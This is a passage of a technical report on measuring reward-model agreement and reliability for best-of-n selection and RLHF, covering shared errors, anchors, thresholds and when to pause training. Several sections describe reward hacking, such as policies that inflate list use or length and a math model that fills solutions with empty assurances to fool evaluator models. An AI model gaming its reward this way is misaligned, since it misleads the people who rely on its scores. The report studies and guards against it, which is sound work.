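This ratio turns negative as soon as further training lowers the held-out score, even if the total still looks good. The ratio at which to stop training has to be chosen separately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for a similar improvement, so comparisons between the two methods should match the selecting model's score instead of the KL divergence.

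The developer should also check whether the policy's answers score higher than almost everything in the preference data, because agreement on held-out pairs provides little evidence about scores in that range. Bai and colleagues found that their policy's answers scored that high on harmlessness but not on helpfulness, and concluded that they had optimized harmlessness too far.

Three policy runs, each against a different reward model, are a reasonable minimum, because resampling prompts cannot show how much results vary between training runs. If the developer plans to reuse a reward model, one of these runs should start from a fresh policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, some reward models worked well for the policy trained alongside them but poorly for new policies trained on the finished reward.

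## Testing for errors that all the models share

Comparing reward models with each other cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. To find one, a developer needs an anchor, a measure of answer quality that doesn't come from those models.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab write each model's score as the answer's true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error. Centring the scores removes the offset. The error then splits into a part c that all the models share and a part u that belongs to one model. For model j and answer y,

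score = q(y) + c(y) + uⱼ(y).

Suppose that these parts are independent and that the individual errors of J models have equal variance. Measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the models' scores for an answer and their mean. Then

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

The shared error appears in full in the average and not at all in the disagreement. Two ensembles of four models show how misleading this can be:

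| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Variance of individual error | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| Error variance of the average score | 0.325 | 0.925 |

The models in ensemble B disagree one ninth as much as those in ensemble A, but their average has almost three times the error variance.

Whether an error counts as shared depends on which models the researcher compares. For example, reward models built on the same base model share a value bias inherited from it, but that bias becomes at least partly individual when the comparison includes reward models built on other bases.

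### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the models' scores can measure the shared error without further assumptions. Take any function h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the answers to each prompt. Define a second version of quality and of shared error:

q′ = q + h and c′ = c − h.

The two changes cancel, so q′ + c′ + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ for every model and answer. Both versions therefore give the same scores, and the same value for every statistic computed from them, including correlations, variance components and transferred gain. The shared error differs between the versions, so the scores cannot determine it.

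Two choices of h show the range of possibilities. If h = c, the shared error disappears, and whatever the models agree on is true quality. If h instead makes all answers to the same prompt equally good, the models' agreement is entirely error. For example, if five reward models all prefer longer answers, their scores would be identical whether people want longer answers or don't care about length.

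Assumptions about how quality and bias affect the scores can narrow the range. Afrin and Shihab cite CARE, a method that estimates quality without labels by modeling the biases that several judges share. Its results depend on those assumptions, and checking them again requires outside evidence.

### Reward hacks that survived ensembling

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs, then looked for ways the policies' answers had drifted from the preference data. They found five such changes, and averaging the scores prevented none of them.

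On the chat task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were in list format. After training against the ensemble, the policy used lists in roughly half of its answers. Policies trained against just one reward model used lists about as often for three of the five models. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so counting them in the preference data would not have predicted the problem.

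On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but training amplified both preferences far beyond anything in the data. In the third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer chances to get one wrong. Ensembles helped little on this task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model encouraged the same easy strategy.

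One explanation for why ensembles can miss shared errors is that models trained on the same preference pairs tend to disagree on close comparisons, but can all extrapolate in the same direction on the unfamiliar answers that optimization produces. Their disagreement is therefore more informative for close comparisons than for these unfamiliar answers.

A larger ensemble would not solve the problem. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study reward models drawn independently from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. Let r̄ be the average reward over that whole distribution. In the terms used above, r̄ is quality plus shared error. Their argument has two steps:

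1. If two bounded reward functions give similar scores to the starting policy's answers, the policies that best fit them under a KL penalty reach similar true quality. The difference in quality is at most a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores.
2. The average of n independently drawn reward models approaches r̄, and the typical difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

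The true quality of the policy trained against the ensemble therefore approaches that of a policy trained against r̄, at a rate of 1/√n. The policy trained against r̄ is the best achievable if the reward models share no error. Otherwise, adding more models only brings the ensemble's policy closer to one that fits the shared error.

The theorem gives little guidance on how many models are enough. Its constant can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score and β is the strength of the penalty. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion. The theorem also assumes that training finds the optimal policy, but the algorithms in the paper's experiments did not find it.

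Using different kinds of models does not guarantee protection against shared errors either. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They asked language models whether each solution was correct and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the Qwen model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. By then, the solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

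Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. These evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on preference pairs, so the experiment shows that a mixed panel can fail this way but doesn't measure how often a panel of reward models would.

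### The effective number of models

The effective number of models expresses how much averaging actually helps. If the errors of J models have equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × [1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J].

This equals σ² divided by

effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

The effective number of independent models is J if the models' errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. If the correlation ρ is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. For example, models whose errors correlate at 0.5 are never equivalent to more than two independent models, however many the developer adds.

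In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, not their scores, because accurate models have highly correlated scores even if their errors are unrelated. The 770-million-parameter summary models from the earlier example had a reliability of about 0.77, so 23% of the variance in their scores is error specific to each model. If the other 77% all reflects differences in summary quality, the errors are uncorrelated and the effective number of models is five. If 10 of those 77 percentage points are shared error, ρ is 0.10/0.33 = 0.30 and the effective number is 2.3. Using the score correlation of 0.77 as ρ would give 1.2 in both cases.

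Afrin and Shihab also estimated the effective number for the four reward models in their best-of-n test, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They again used the fifth model, built on Llama, as the stand-in for true quality. The four models were equivalent to 1.56 independent models on answers from one small language model and 1.49 on answers from another. These estimates have no confidence intervals, and they depend heavily on the quality of the stand-in.

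*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as an error when it differed from the most common label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise this only to about 2.6.

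The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. Ambiguous items explain only part of the correlation. On items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the effective number of independent judges was still only 2.67.

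The result was similar for preference pairs. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes, and their majority was right on 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. In the sentence task, errors correlated at about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93.

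Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three such datasets. This comparison favors people because the correct label was the majority view of the same annotators, so a mistake that most of them made would count as the right answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same problem on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, or from wrong options that are more plausible than the others.

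More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. In a regression on the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the predicted rate was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company or architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy. A developer should therefore measure the correlation of errors directly rather than infer it from the models' names or makers.

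### Human labels and exact checkers

The most direct test is to have people judge pairs of answers on which all the reward models agree, including pairs with answers from the optimized policy. If people clearly prefer the lower-scored answer in 9% of 350 such pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Each pair needs several votes, as with high-disagreement pairs. The annotators should not be the people who labeled the training data, because the reward models have already learned those people's judgments.

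Some tasks have exact checkers, such as the known answer to a math problem, a set of tests for a computer program, or a rule about the format of an output. A checker makes almost no errors, but it covers only the property it checks, so a reward model could judge arithmetic correctly and still overrate flattery.

Afrin and Shihab used GSM8K answers to test an ensemble of five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A perfect selector would have found a correct solution for 36.7% of the 120 test problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score found one for only 10.0%, 2.8 percentage points more than a single reward model did on average. CARE, the method that models shared biases, reached 9.2%, but 120 problems are too few to distinguish it from plain averaging.

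A checker also needs a mixture of right and wrong answers. Afrin and Shihab tried to use HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, but their language model solved none of the problems, so every answer got the same result and the checker couldn't show which were better.

Giving the evaluator the true answer in a small share of prompts may be enough to limit some kinds of reward hacking during training. When Rentschler and Roberts did this in 10% of prompts, accuracy no longer collapsed, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The logarithmic reward may be one reason so few were enough. An evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability of 99% returns a reward of −0.01, while one that has been shown the true answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1% for a wrong answer returns −6.9, so even rare checks can have a large effect on training. This may not carry over to reward models, which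 usually cannot take a reference answer as input.

### Another meaning of reliability

An outside judge can also score a large pool of answers once, so that developers can test many reward models against it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, propose a measure called RETA for this purpose. For each prompt, it takes the share η of answers that the reward model scores highest and calculates

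RETA(η) = (outside judge's average score for those answers) / (outside judge's average score for all answers),

and then averages over prompts. A value of 1 means that the reward model selects no better than chance. If the top 10% of answers average 7.7 and all answers average 7.0, RETA is 1.1. Chen and colleagues prefer this to the quality of the single best-scored answer, which varies much more from sample to sample. A value that falls as η gets smaller is a warning that the reward model overrates its favorite answers.

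The name stands for "reliable at η", but the metric measures quality as judged from outside, which is closer to validity than to reliability. It does not show whether a retrained reward model would give the same scores.

The benchmark has 100 prompts with 256 answers each. GPT-4 scored all the answers for about $200, and testing another reward model requires no further labels. But GPT-4 is itself a learned judge. If it and the reward model both favor long answers, RETA will be too high. RETA also depends on where the judge's scale starts, since adding a point to every score moves the ratio closer to 1. Results from different judges are therefore not comparable.

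### Controlled edits of length and format

Another approach is to change one feature of an answer without changing its quality. A developer might turn a paragraph into a list, or add a sentence that repeats an earlier point. If the edit leaves quality unchanged, q cancels from the margin between the two versions:

margin of model j = [c(edited) − c(original)] + [uⱼ(edited) − uⱼ(original)].

The average margin over many models and answers then estimates how much the shared error raises an edited answer's score. For example, if turning paragraphs into lists raises the scores from four reward models by an average of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 points, the similar increases confirm that the models share a bias toward lists of about 0.6 points.

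This test assumes that the edits don't change an answer's quality. An edit can break that assumption, for example by turning a paragraph into a list that is easier to read, so people should compare a sample of the edited answers with the originals. The developer should also include a control edit that rewords the answer but keeps its length and format, because reward models may score an answer differently just because it was reworded.

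Controlled edits can reveal only biases that someone thought to test. A good way to find candidates is to compare the optimized policy's answers with the preference data on simple measures such as length, the share of lists, copied text and the number of figures, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. A large difference shows which edits to try first, though it doesn't prove an error. Afrin and Shihab point to related stress tests by Akter and colleagues, which use controlled changes to separate improvements in content from features that only raise the score.

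### When the anchor is noisy

Errors in an anchor can look exactly like shared errors in the reward models. Suppose that an anchor measures quality with an error η of its own. Write eⱼ = c + uⱼ for model j's total error. The researcher estimates it by subtracting the anchor from the model's score:

estimated error of model j = (q + eⱼ) − (q + η) = eⱼ − η.

The same −η appears in the estimated error of every model. Afrin and Shihab show that if η is independent of the models' errors, it adds its variance to the covariance between the estimated errors of every pair of models, just as a real shared error would. It does not affect disagreement between the models.

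A noisy anchor can greatly distort the estimated effective number of models. If four reward models have independent errors with a variance of 1, the effective number is 4. If a researcher measures those errors against an equally noisy anchor, the estimated correlation is 0.5 and the effective number appears to be 1.6.

That is close to the estimate of 1.56 for four real reward models. The published figures imply an error variance of about 1.70 for a typical model and 1.09 for the average of the four. If independent anchor noise contributes 0.5 to each variance, the effective number is 2.0. If it contributes 0.89, the effective number is 4, which means the models share no error. The estimate therefore doesn't determine how much error the four models share.

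An anchor can also hide shared error, because subtracting it cancels any mistake it shares with the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they evaluated their policies. Heavy optimization appeared to do less damage when the evaluator was a large reward model trained on the same preference pairs than when it was PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those pairs. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they graded models using another model's answers as the key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because any mistake they shared with the key was marked correct.

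Two independent anchors solve the problem of noise. The researcher estimates one model's error with the first anchor and another model's error with the second, and calculates the covariance:

Cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ).

With two anchors, the anchors' errors cancel out of the estimate if they are independent of each other and of the models' errors. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the error of a four-model average had a true variance of 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 with one anchor whose errors had a variance of 1, and 0.623 with two anchors.

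Two reward models are hard to make independent, even when they come from different families. Afrin and Shihab compared anchors built on Llama and Mistral. The two anchors' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one anchor was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. Anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out reward model, are a better choice. For open-ended prompts, a developer could use ratings from two separate groups of people, although the groups may share some preferences unrelated to quality.

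Even good anchors may not provide a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab used two anchors to replace the assumption about rare errors in their bound on best-of-n with a known range of possible scores. The result is a certificate, a limit on how far selection can overstate quality that holds with a chosen probability. It starts from an estimate of the error variance and adds a margin for having only m pairs of answers, each pair from a different prompt:

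margin = 4 × √[log(1/0.025) / (2m)].

They tested the certificate on GSM8K with exact answers as one anchor, a held-out reward model as the other, and m = 80. The margin was 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. In all 855 combinations of reward models, averaging rules and values of n, the certificate was valid but uninformative, since it allowed the largest overstatement that the range of scores made possible.

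Reducing the margin to the size of the estimated variance would take about 100,000 pairs. The number is this high in large part because the formula depends on the range of possible errors and does not depend on their observed variation, which was small. A formula that accounted for that variation would probably need far fewer pairs, but still many more than 80.

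## Setting agreement thresholds for use in optimization

A developer who has measured how well reward models agree still has to decide whether they agree well enough to optimize a policy against them. Researchers often borrow reliability cut-offs from other fields, but the people who proposed them had narrower purposes in mind than many later users.

### Where the familiar cut-offs come from

The usual labels for Cohen's kappa come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. In the paper's example, two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to none, and chose the same class for 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 patients in New Orleans. Landis and Koch wanted consistent terms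 for discussing such results. They described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary", and the labels do not indicate how much agreement a diagnosis requires.

For Krippendorff's alpha, the usual minimum is 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Klaus Krippendorff proposed these limits for content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories and researchers draw conclusions from the results. The minimum depends on the research. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rated 40 newspaper articles about an election, with an alpha of 0.76. By resampling the ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The ratings would therefore be safe to use in research that requires an alpha of 0.70, but not in research that requires 0.80.

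For the intraclass correlation, many researchers follow Koo and Li, who call values below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good and above 0.90 excellent. According to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, these labels require at least three raters and at least 30 varied items, and researchers should apply them to the 95% confidence interval instead of the estimate alone. It also notes that there is no standard acceptable value. Cut-offs can also change when papers cite them. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* credits Koo and Li with cut-offs of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75, which the orthopaedics article attributes to Cicchetti and Sparrow.

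Researchers who treat a reliability of 0.70 as acceptable usually cite Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) checked the textbook in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* and found that Nunnally accepted 0.70 only in the early stages of research, to save time, and recommended 0.80 for basic research. When important decisions depend on individual scores, he called for at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. Of 40 recent articles that cited Nunnally for the 0.70 rule, only 4 applied it to early research or the development of a new scale.

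Best-of-n depends on individual scores, so Nunnally's strictest standard seems the closest fit. But even at a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of a score is √(1 − 0.90) = 0.32 standard deviations. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) criticizes the advice that a reliability of 0.80 or 0.90 makes a test precise enough for individuals, because judging precision requires looking at the standard error.

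The conventions can also contradict one another. The 770-million-parameter summary models from different pretraining runs agreed on 78% of comparisons, and their margins had an estimated correlation of 0.77. Here is how each convention would describe them:

| Convention | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch, kappa | 0.56 | Moderate |
| Krippendorff, alpha for choices | 0.56 | Too low even for tentative conclusions |
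| Koo and Li, intraclass correlation | 0.77 | Good |
| Cicchetti and Sparrow, intraclass correlation | 0.77 | Excellent |
| Nunnally, reliability | 0.77 | Enough for early research, too low for basic research |

### Fixed conventions and thresholds derived from use

A fixed convention for setting the threshold lets readers compare results from different papers. It also makes it harder for developers to choose a threshold after seeing the results, when they can find one that the reward model passes.

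The textbook chapter *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. The same is true of reward model accuracy. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n sampling by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided that they shared the policy's lineage and were trained on similar prompts. A minimum score of 60 would therefore be informative for best-of-n sampling, but it would reject reward models that work just as well in reinforcement learning.

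The main studies of reward models do not propose an agreement threshold. Eisenstein and colleagues report how often their models agree but not how much agreement is enough, and Malik and colleagues set no pass mark for their benchmark. Laboratories may have unpublished thresholds.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the procedure but let the threshold depend on the use. The developer should write down the threshold and the reasons for it before seeing any results.

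### Choosing the smallest acceptable transferred gain

The first decision is how strongly to optimize, for example n = 64 in best-of-n. The second is the smallest acceptable transferred gain, g. A retrained reward model must give the selected answers at least this share of the gain in score they received from the reward model used to select them.

A developer can choose g by deciding how much of the improvement from selection they are willing to lose to training noise. If the repeatable part of the score and the noise are normally distributed, selecting with a score of reliability R achieves √R of the improvement from a noise-free score. Under the same assumptions, the transferred gain to a retrained model equals R. A developer who accepts a 5% loss therefore needs g = 0.95² = 0.90, and one who accepts a 2.5% loss needs g = 0.95. A single reward model with a reliability of 0.77 loses about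 12%.

A developer may also want to limit how far the score overstates the improvement. With n = 64, the summaries chosen by a single 770-million-parameter model gained 2.12 points on that model's own scores. If the developer allows at most 0.2 points of that gain to be training noise, g must be at least 1 − 0.2/2.12 = 0.91. With n = 2, the gain is 0.58 points, so a g of 0.66 is enough. A reward model with a g between 0.66 and 0.91 is therefore acceptable for choosing between two summaries but not among 64.

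These calculations treat everything the models agree on as quality. If they share errors, the real loss is larger.

### How many reward models to average

If one reward model is not reliable enough, averaging several may be. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of k models from separate pretraining runs, each with a reliability of r, has a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Under the same assumptions as above, this is also the expected transferred gain from the average to another such model. Requiring it to be at least g and solving for k gives

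k ≥ g(1 − r) / [r(1 − g)].

With r = 0.77 and g = 0.90, this is 0.90 × 0.23 / (0.77 × 0.10) = 2.7, so three models are enough. With g = 0.95 the result is 5.7, so the developer needs six. The table gives the number of models for other values:

| Reliability of one model | g = 0.80 | g = 0.90 | g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.77 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

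The formula requires a separate pretraining run for each model. As the variance components showed, averaging more fine-tuning seeds of one pretrained model cannot raise agreement above 0.82, so it would not reach 0.90.

Results published by Eisenstein and colleagues can be used to check this reasoning. They averaged the scores of five reward models, either from five pretraining runs or from five fine-tuning seeds on one run, and used the average for best-of-n selection. A larger T5 reward model rated the answers chosen by both kinds of ensemble higher than those chosen by a single reward model. If quality rises with √R, the reliabilities estimated from agreement rates can be used to predict how much of the improvement from five pretraining runs a developer would get from five fine-tuning seeds. The predictions and ratios below are this report's own calculations and use the same assumptions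 as the earlier ones.

| Task and parameters | Predicted share of the improvement | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 24% | 21% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 25% | 23% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 39% | 45% |
| Replies, 220 million | 33% | 38% |
| Replies, 770 million | 42% | 41% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 54% | 60% |

The predictions are within 7 percentage points in every row, which is good evidence that the estimated reliabilities are useful for planning best-of-n. However, the larger model learned from the same preference pairs, so the check covers training noise but not errors that all the models share.

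The reinforcement learning results show that relying on the formula alone is risky. Five 220-million-parameter summary models from separate pretraining runs have an estimated reliability of 0.96, which meets either threshold. Yet when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against their average, the larger model scored the policy's summaries at −0.34 points with a penalty of β = 0.03 and −0.82 with β = 0.01. With 770-million-parameter models, the scores were 1.85 and 2.04. As with single models, high agreement on the starting policy's answers did not predict the low scores, so the developer has to repeat the test on the optimized policy's answers.

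### Testing against the threshold

Small studies can produce estimates above the threshold by luck. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a handbook chapter, describes a simulation in which purely random ratings counted as "excellent" under the usual comparison with fixed bands. The chapter recommends giving a study the highest label that its agreement reaches with at least 95% probability. The equivalent rule for reward models is that the lower 95% confidence limit of the transferred gain, not just the estimate, must exceed g.

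This makes the test harder to pass than the formula for k suggests. Suppose g is 0.90 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The estimate must then be at least 0.90 + 1.64 × 0.02 = 0.933. The average of three models with a reliability of 0.77 has an expected transferred gain of 0.91, which meets the requirement. It would still pass the test only about 12% of the time, while an average of six models would pass about 84% of the time.

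Adding prompts often takes less compute than training more models. Under the normal model, about 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.02 for best-of-64, and 800 prompts give 0.01. A developer who uses the five public T5 pretraining runs could average four reward models and hold out the fifth. The expected transferred gain is then 0.93, and the chance of passing the threshold is about 45% with 200 prompts and 92% with 800. These estimates don't include the uncertainty from having only one held-out model, which more prompts cannot reduce.

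The choice of held-out model can matter more than the precision of the estimate. Given enough prompts, a test that varied only the fine-tuning seed would pass a single 770-million-parameter model at g = 0.90, because 92% of its gain transfers to models from the same pretraining run. Only 74% transfers to models from other runs, so the result would be wrong for any claim about more than one pretrained model. Testing more prompts would increase the developer's confidence in the result without correcting the error.

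### A worked gate

The following pass/fail test is for a developer who wants to choose the best of 64 summaries by averaging the scores of four 770-million-parameter reward models. No study has validated the test, and its numbers are partly a matter of judgment.

1. **Write the plan.** Record n = 64, g = 0.90, the topics, the prompts and the held-out models before scoring anything.

2. **Test agreement.** Sample answers to 800 new prompts from the policy that will be in use. Select with the average of the four reward models, and score the selected answers with a fifth from another pretraining run. The lower confidence limit of the transferred gain must exceed 0.90.

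3. **Test against an anchor.** Use new human judgments, or an exact checker where one exists. The selected answers must be better than random ones, and the answers selected with n = 64 must be no worse than those selected with n = 16. A reward model that fails this test should not pass the gate, however high its agreement.

4. **Test each topic separately.** For every important topic, the lower confidence limit of the transferred gain must exceed 0.80, and the selected answers must be better than random ones according to the anchor.

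The anchor test has to check for specific biases as well as overall agreement with people. Kishore's simulated ratings were biased toward length, yet they also met the pass marks used in automated essay scoring, which include a correlation of at least 0.70 with human scores and an average within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. The ratings had a correlation of 0.88 and a difference of 0.01.

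For tasks with exact checkers, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and recorded how often a reward model's top choice among n answers was correct, for every n up to 32. If the success rate at n = 32 is lower than the highest rate at any smaller n, the reward model has started to favor wrong answers. Many reward models showed this pattern on programming problems. To keep the test informative, Frick and colleagues generally left out questions that the language model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

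Each topic needs its own threshold because a good average can hide a bad result. One of the best reward models that Malik and colleagues tested averaged 76.7% across six categories. It scored 95.8% on safety but only 37.2% on following precise instructions, where guessing would give 25%. Average agreement can hide the same kind of problem. If topics have similar gains, and 95% of the gain transfers on nine tenths of the prompts but only 50% on the rest, the average is still 90.5%. For this reason, Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, recommends computing agreement for subsets of categories. Researchers can then see how much reliability improves without an unreliable category. Similarly, a developer whose reward model fails only on programming could still use it for other topics.

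The agreement threshold for each topic should be lower than the overall threshold, because each topic has fewer prompts and the reward model has to pass every test. If it has a 90% chance of passing on each of six topics, and the results are independent, it has only a 53% chance of passing all six.

Malik and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark. A developer may therefore have to train against reward models from the policy's lineage and use the others only for testing.

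### When to pause training

In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers keep changing, so a reward model that meets an agreement threshold at the start can fail it later. How far training can safely go depends partly on the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the average of five 770-million-parameter reward models and scored the policies with a larger reward model. When they weakened the KL penalty from β = 0.03 to β = 0.01, the score rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with models from separate pretraining runs, but fell from 1.66 to 1.56 with models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed.

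The transfer between neighboring checkpoints reveals such a decline sooner than the total does. If 95% of a policy's first 2 points of gain transfers but only 70% of the next half point, the total is still (1.90 + 0.35) / 2.5 = 90%. The developer should pause training in either of these cases:

- Less than half of the gain since the previous checkpoint transfers, twice in a row. Most of the latest improvement is then specific to the reward model used for training.
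- The held-out model's average score falls by more than twice the standard error of the change.

Waiting for two low results in a row prevents many false alarms. If each of eight checkpoints has a 5% chance of a low result by luck, about 34% of training runs will have at least one. Two in a row are much rarer, but waiting for the second one delays detection of a gradual decline by one checkpoint.

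During the pause, people or an exact checker should compare answers from the latest checkpoint with answers from the last one that passed. If the newer answers are better, the held-out model may be wrong, and training can continue. If they are worse, the developer should return to the earlier checkpoint. Before release, that checkpoint must still pass the complete gate, with a held-out model that was not used in the decision to pause.

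Agreement with the held-out model can also stay high while both models reward the same mistake, so the developer should repeat the anchor test at a few scheduled checkpoints, whether or not agreement has fallen.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

Wrongly passing a reward model lets the policy learn chance features of one training run, while wrongly failing it discards a useful model and may leave the developer with something worse. The single 770-million-parameter models would fail at g = 0.90, but when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to choose the best of 64 summaries, the larger model rated the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 79% of the time. Averaging models from five pretraining runs raised this to 85%. A developer who rejected the single model and went back to unselected summaries would lose most of the available improvement.

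The relative costs determine how certain the developer needs to be. Let q be the probability that the true transferred gain is below g, W the cost of a wrong pass and F the cost of a wrong failure. Passing has an expected cost of q × W, and failing has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. Passing is cheaper when

q < F / (F + W).

Requiring 95% confidence that agreement meets the threshold makes sense if a wrong pass is 19 times as bad as a wrong failure. That ratio may be reasonable for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights and can take weeks to repeat. In best-of-n, the developer can switch to another reward model at any time, so a wrong pass may be only four times as bad, in which case 80% confidence is enough. Hayes and Krippendorff use resampling to estimate q, the probability that agreement is below the threshold. A developer can do the same by resampling prompts and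 reward models, although the estimate will be rough if the reward models come from only a few pretraining runs.

### Selecting models for agreement

Once reward models must meet an agreement threshold, developers have a reason to increase agreement in ways that don't improve the scores. The simplest way is to train many models and keep those that agree most. Ten reward models form 45 pairs. If every pair truly agrees on 78% of comparisons and the developer measures agreement on 100 comparisons, the best pair could appear to agree on about 87% by luck. Measuring that pair again on new comparisons would reveal the error.

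New comparisons do not help if the selected models agree because they share a flaw. Frick and colleagues tested a rule that prefers the longer answer. On programming problems, it picked the correct answer only 31% of the time, yet two copies of the rule would agree on every pair. If three of the ten reward models rely heavily on length and the other seven make varied mistakes, selecting for agreement will tend to keep those three.

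Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that choosing coders who know each other well, or letting them settle doubtful cases by consensus, produces deceptively high agreement in content analysis. Similarly, building every reward model on the same base or removing contested pairs from the test set raises measured agreement without showing that an independently trained model would give the same scores.

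Developers should therefore choose reward models by their accuracy on held-out preference pairs and their results against an anchor, and measure agreement only afterwards. They should also report how many models they trained and why they dropped any of them. The same rules should apply to the held-out models, since swapping one for a model that agrees more would also make the test easier to pass.

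## What to do with models that disagree

A developer whose reward models fail an agreement test can combine several models' scores into one, optimize less, or change the models' training data. Most of the published evidence is about combining scores, and researchers have had trouble finding a method that beats a plain average.

### Combining the scores

Suppose five reward models score three answers to one prompt, and each model's scores are centred by subtracting its average score on the same set of reference answers.

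| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

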